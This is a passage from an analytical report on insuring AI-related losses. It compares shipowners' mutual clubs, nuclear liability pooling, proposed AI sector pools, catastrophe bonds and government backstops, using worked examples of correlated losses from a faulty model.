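Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that the claim now exceeds $2.8 billion, the largest in the clubs' history. It is also the first to reach the extra reinsurance, the last layer before a call on shipowners. When the accident happened, the clubs and their reinsurers could pay up to $3.1 billion on a single claim (S&P Global, 2024). The clubs' own layers therefore bear the first $100 million, the main reinsurance pays the next $2 billion, and the extra layer pays about $700 million. That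 leaves about $300 million before shipowners elsewhere in the world would have to contribute.

One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million of its share, and the clubs advanced the money until it agreed to pay. They could do this because they had built up $6.8 billion in reserves. A new AI pool would have hardly any reserves, so a similar refusal could force it to ask its members for more money immediately.

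The people harmed might still have received very little. The ship's owner and operator asked a court to limit their liability under an 1851 law to about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship. They eventually agreed to pay the state $2.25 billion, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). If the court had accepted that limit, the reinsurers would have paid nothing and Maryland would have borne most of its own loss. Gard notes that clubs require members to use any right to limit their liability, to protect the common fund. An AI pool would have the same reason to fight applicants' claims.

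The *Dali* accident was expensive but easy to share, because almost every other ship was unharmed. Reinsurers are more cautious about losses that could hit many ships at once. For most risks, the clubs can claim on the main reinsurance as many times a year as they need. Since 2022, however, the layers above $750 million have had annual limits on what they will pay for malicious cyber attacks and for pandemics. The UK Club puts each limit at $1.6 billion for 2026–27. (Skuld gives $1.35 billion for pandemics, which was the limit the year before.) If claims exceed a limit, the clubs share the excess among themselves.

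These annual limits are probably a better guide than the *Dali* to how reinsurers would treat AI pools, because a faulty model, like malicious software, can reach thousands of firms in a day.

### What the law promises after a nuclear accident

American nuclear operators have a simpler version of the same structure under the Price-Anderson Act. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each plant site currently buys $500 million of private insurance, and the owners of all 95 participating reactors share any accident costs above that, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A 5 per cent surcharge can bring the two layers to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

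Owners would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $158 million would take over six years. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* provides a way to pay victims sooner. If claims exceed the yearly payments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ask Congress for the money, or borrow it from the Treasury if Congress has approved the borrowing. The owners then repay it with interest. The NRC can also guarantee the payments of an owner that is short of cash and take a lien on its plant. This support makes the owners' promise to one another much more reliable than a call for payments in a private AI pool, where the remaining members have to cover a bankrupt member's share.

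Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damages from an accident at one of today's large reactors exceed the industry's $16.3 billion, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it considers necessary. Congress may tax nuclear operators to pay for this, but the Act sets aside no money, and the operators owe nothing more unless Congress imposes such a tax. Victims therefore can't count on being paid in full. Some papers on AI nevertheless cite the Act as a case where the government pays for the worst losses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), for example, lists the Act's indemnities for nuclear operators among the ways governments have acted as insurers of last resort.

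The government's promise used to be firmer. A 1975 memo at the Ford Library shows that the limit per accident was then $560 million, with $125 million from private insurance and $435 million from the government. Under the Act's formula, the government's $500 million indemnity shrinks by a dollar for every dollar of required cover above $60 million. It therefore reaches zero when required cover reaches $560 million, a level that large reactors passed long ago.

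The government still indemnifies small reactors. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, a design the NRC was reviewing in 2025, would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would cover the next $486 million. The smallest plants therefore get the most help under the Act.

No American accident has exceeded the first layer. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that a similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, since operators would contribute once for each damaged reactor. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

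### Layers for AI

Afroze models her sector pools on the shipowners' clubs. A pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the sector pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and joint reinsurance would cover the rest. If a diagnostic system led to a $600 million claim, the healthcare pool would pay $50 million, the sector pools together would pay $450 million, and reinsurers would pay $100 million. She also suggests the pools could set up their own reinsurer, like Hydra. Her plan has no final call on members, so it is unclear who would pay if the reinsurance ran out.

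Sharing losses between AI sectors would be harder than sharing them between shipping clubs. The clubs offer broadly similar cover, and a manager at one club can recognise a badly run ship insured by another. Afroze separates the AI sectors because they need different expertise. Suppose a trading agent causes a $450 million loss. If five pools share the middle layer equally, the financial pool pays $130 million and the other four pay $80 million each, so firms that know little about trading bear 71 per cent of the loss. Those firms would have good reason to demand inspections of the banks, but they would have to hire somebody to carry them out.

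For catastrophes caused by the most capable models, Trout and colleagues sketch a larger system of layered cover. Private insurers would provide the first layer, set prices and handle claims. A developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds, which transfer losses to investors, would add more cover. Governments would provide most of the money for the largest catastrophes. Trout and colleagues give no fixed amounts but think private markets could cope with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. For ordinary businesses that use AI agents, they expect layered cover worth billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

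Afroze's pools would protect vendors and deployers, while the tower would mainly protect developers. A hospital whose AI system failed might have claims under both. The contracts would need to specify which pays first, or each could delay payment until the other paid.

### One fault in five pools

Nesting works badly when small losses happen everywhere at once. Suppose 100 deployers belong to five sector pools of 20 members each, with Afroze's layers. Members in every sector use the same model, and a faulty update costs 12 members of each pool $50 million apiece. (The figures are invented, and they leave out what members pay towards their own losses.)

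The total damage is $3 billion, but no single claim exceeds $50 million. Each pool therefore pays all twelve of its claims, a total of $600 million, and the upper layers pay nothing. If one deployer had caused all the damage, resulting in a single $3 billion claim, reinsurers would have paid $2.5 billion of it.

The result depends on how the rules count claims:

| How the rules count the 60 claims | Each pool bears | Reinsurers pay in total | Average cost per member |
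|---|---|---|---|
| As 60 separate losses | $600 million | $0 | $30 million |
| As five losses, one for each pool | $500 million | $500 million | $25 million |
| As one loss | $100 million | $2.5 billion | $5 million |

Counting each pool's claims as one loss helps little when the fault hits all five pools. Each pool has $450 million of losses in the layer they share, so each receives $450 million from the group and pays the same amount back. Sharing between pools helps when one sector has large losses and the others don't. If only the financial pool had suffered the fault, counting its claims as one loss would have cut its cost from $600 million to $140 million.

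In this case all five pools lose the same amount, so moving money between them doesn't help. The average cost is $30 million per member however the deployers arrange their pools, unless someone outside pays. The same problem arose in Valencia during droughts, when no canal had much water to spare for the others.

The example may overstate how far one fault would spread. If the three providers that supply over 80 per cent of deployments were equally popular among these 100 deployers, each would supply about 27, fewer than half the 60 affected in the example. But 27 losses of $50 million would cost the five pools an average of $270 million each, and the upper layers still wouldn't pay.

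Trout and colleagues mention two reasons why a fault might not reach every customer. Providers offer several models that fail in different ways, and most firms that build applications keep a backup from another provider. But a backup is mainly useful in an outage, when everybody can see the system has stopped. If a hiring model keeps running and quietly rejects good applicants, nobody knows to switch.

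Other causes could affect all three providers' customers together. Attackers might find a malicious instruction that works on every model and spreads from agent to agent. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, without major losses. Three cloud companies also supply about 60 per cent of the computing that AI agents run on. Even pools whose members used entirely different models could suffer a correlated loss if an appeal court expanded AI companies' liability. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

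Pools could at least find out how much they depend on the same AI providers. Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents rely on the same providers. Each of the five pools could ask its members which models they use and compare the answers with the other pools. Otherwise, each pool might think it had spread its risk among 20 different firms, even if those firms all used the same model.

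### Adding claims together

An aggregation clause is a contract term that treats related claims as one loss. In the five-pool example, a clause that applied to every claim from the faulty update would reduce the pools' combined bill from $3 billion to $500 million. Reinsurers would charge to cover the other $2.5 billion, and they might not offer that much cover, given how little specialist AI policies pay out today.

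The clause also creates moral hazard. Ten claims of $50 million would use up the pools' $500 million, and the remaining 50 would cost them nothing. They would have little reason to press their members to switch off the faulty model quickly, or to check whether later claims were genuine. If the pools had to cover 10 per cent of losses above $500 million, they would still lose money on every additional claim, paying another $250 million in this case, or $2.5 million per member.

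A clause based on a common cause would also bring back the argument over whether the model or the deployer's settings were at fault. A stop-loss contract avoids this argument by covering a pool's total claims for the year above a fixed amount, whatever caused them. With a threshold of $200 million, each pool would pay $200 million and reinsurers would pay $2 billion in total. But a pool that reached its threshold by June would have less reason to be careful for the rest of the year.

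### Catastrophe bonds

Investors who buy a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and receive interest. If a specified catastrophe happens before the bond matures, they lose some or all of their money to the insurer that issued it. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. If the five pools had issued a $1 billion bond that paid out in full after the faulty update, their average cost per member would have fallen from $30 million to $20 million.

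The main advantage of a catastrophe bond is that investors put up the money in advance. A reinsurer can refuse to pay, as one did at first after the Baltimore accident, and a pool member can go bankrupt before the pool calls on it for money. Bond investors can still dispute whether the catastrophe meets the bond's definition, but they can't spend the money in the meantime.

That definition, called the trigger, determines how much moral hazard the bond creates. If the bond pays according to the pools' actual losses, the pools can settle claims generously at the investors' expense. If it pays when an outside measurement crosses a threshold, such as a named provider being offline for 24 hours, generous settlements don't affect the payout. But the measurement may not match the loss. The faulty update in the example caused no outage, so a bond with that trigger would have paid nothing.

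AI lawsuits also take too long for an ordinary bond. A three-year bond issued when Derek Mobley sued Workday would have matured before anyone knew what the case would cost. Investors would have to keep their money invested until such lawsuits ended, and would want higher interest in return.

Investors in AI catastrophe bonds may be hard to find. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) point out that bond markets, like insurers, usually need records of past losses. Investors also like hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. But Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage might cost the American economy several trillion dollars if frightened investors and insurers withdrew from AI. Somebody who owned both technology shares and AI catastrophe bonds could then lose money on both.

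### Government backstops

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted major construction projects and grounded airlines. In 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay a deductible based on their premiums. Insurers and the government share losses above the deductible, with the government paying most. The Treasury must later recover much or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance, unless the industry's losses were above a threshold set by law.

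This design would have helped the five pools, because the deductible applies to an insurer's total losses rather than to each claim. Suppose each pool collects $100 million a year in contributions, its deductible is 20 per cent of that, and the government pays 80 per cent of losses above it. Each pool would then bear $136 million of its $600 million loss, and the government would pay the other $464 million.

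The backstop would also weaken members' reasons to take care. Above the deductible, a member's $50 million loss costs its pool only $10 million, or $0.5 million for each of the 20 members. Without the backstop, each member would pay $2.5 million. The later surcharges wouldn't restore much incentive, because careful and careless policyholders alike would pay them. A pool with government support would therefore need members to bear a substantial part of their own losses before anyone else paid.

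Moral hazard remains even if a government refuses to offer a backstop. Trout argues in his 2024 paper that a government can't credibly promise to leave the victims of a major disaster without help, or to let a critical industry collapse. Developers can therefore already expect some rescue without paying for it. He would make them pay in advance through a compulsory government programme covering disasters too large for private insurers.

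Under the programme, developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for every training run, based on how likely the new model was to cause a disaster. Trout contrasts this with the old fees for nuclear indemnities, which depended on a plant's power output. At the standard rate of $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, a plant with 3 million kilowatts paid $90,000 a year, however careful its operators were.

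To estimate the risks, the government would survey experts every year, including the developers' own. It would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. For example, if respondents expected 20 per cent of the group to call a disaster likely and 40 per cent did, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by answering honestly.

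Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, which would leave it with little to gain from lying unless its competitors lied too. He would also survey more independent experts than developers, and fine firms that colluded. A more basic weakness of the survey is that everyone could answer honestly and still misjudge a risk. Trout acknowledges that the survey needs more testing. The fees would help pay for safety research, which could reduce risks even if the estimates were poor.

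Carpenter and colleagues propose a cheaper first step based on another part of the terrorism programme. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what they and the government would pay. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. Nearly all insurers with significant terrorism business have to take part, and the programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

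In a similar exercise for AI, every insurer and pool might estimate what it would lose if one widely used model gave bad advice for a month. The estimates would be rough, since nobody has claims records for such an event. But the five pools would learn before the faulty update that they all depended on the same model, and that their reinsurance wouldn't pay.
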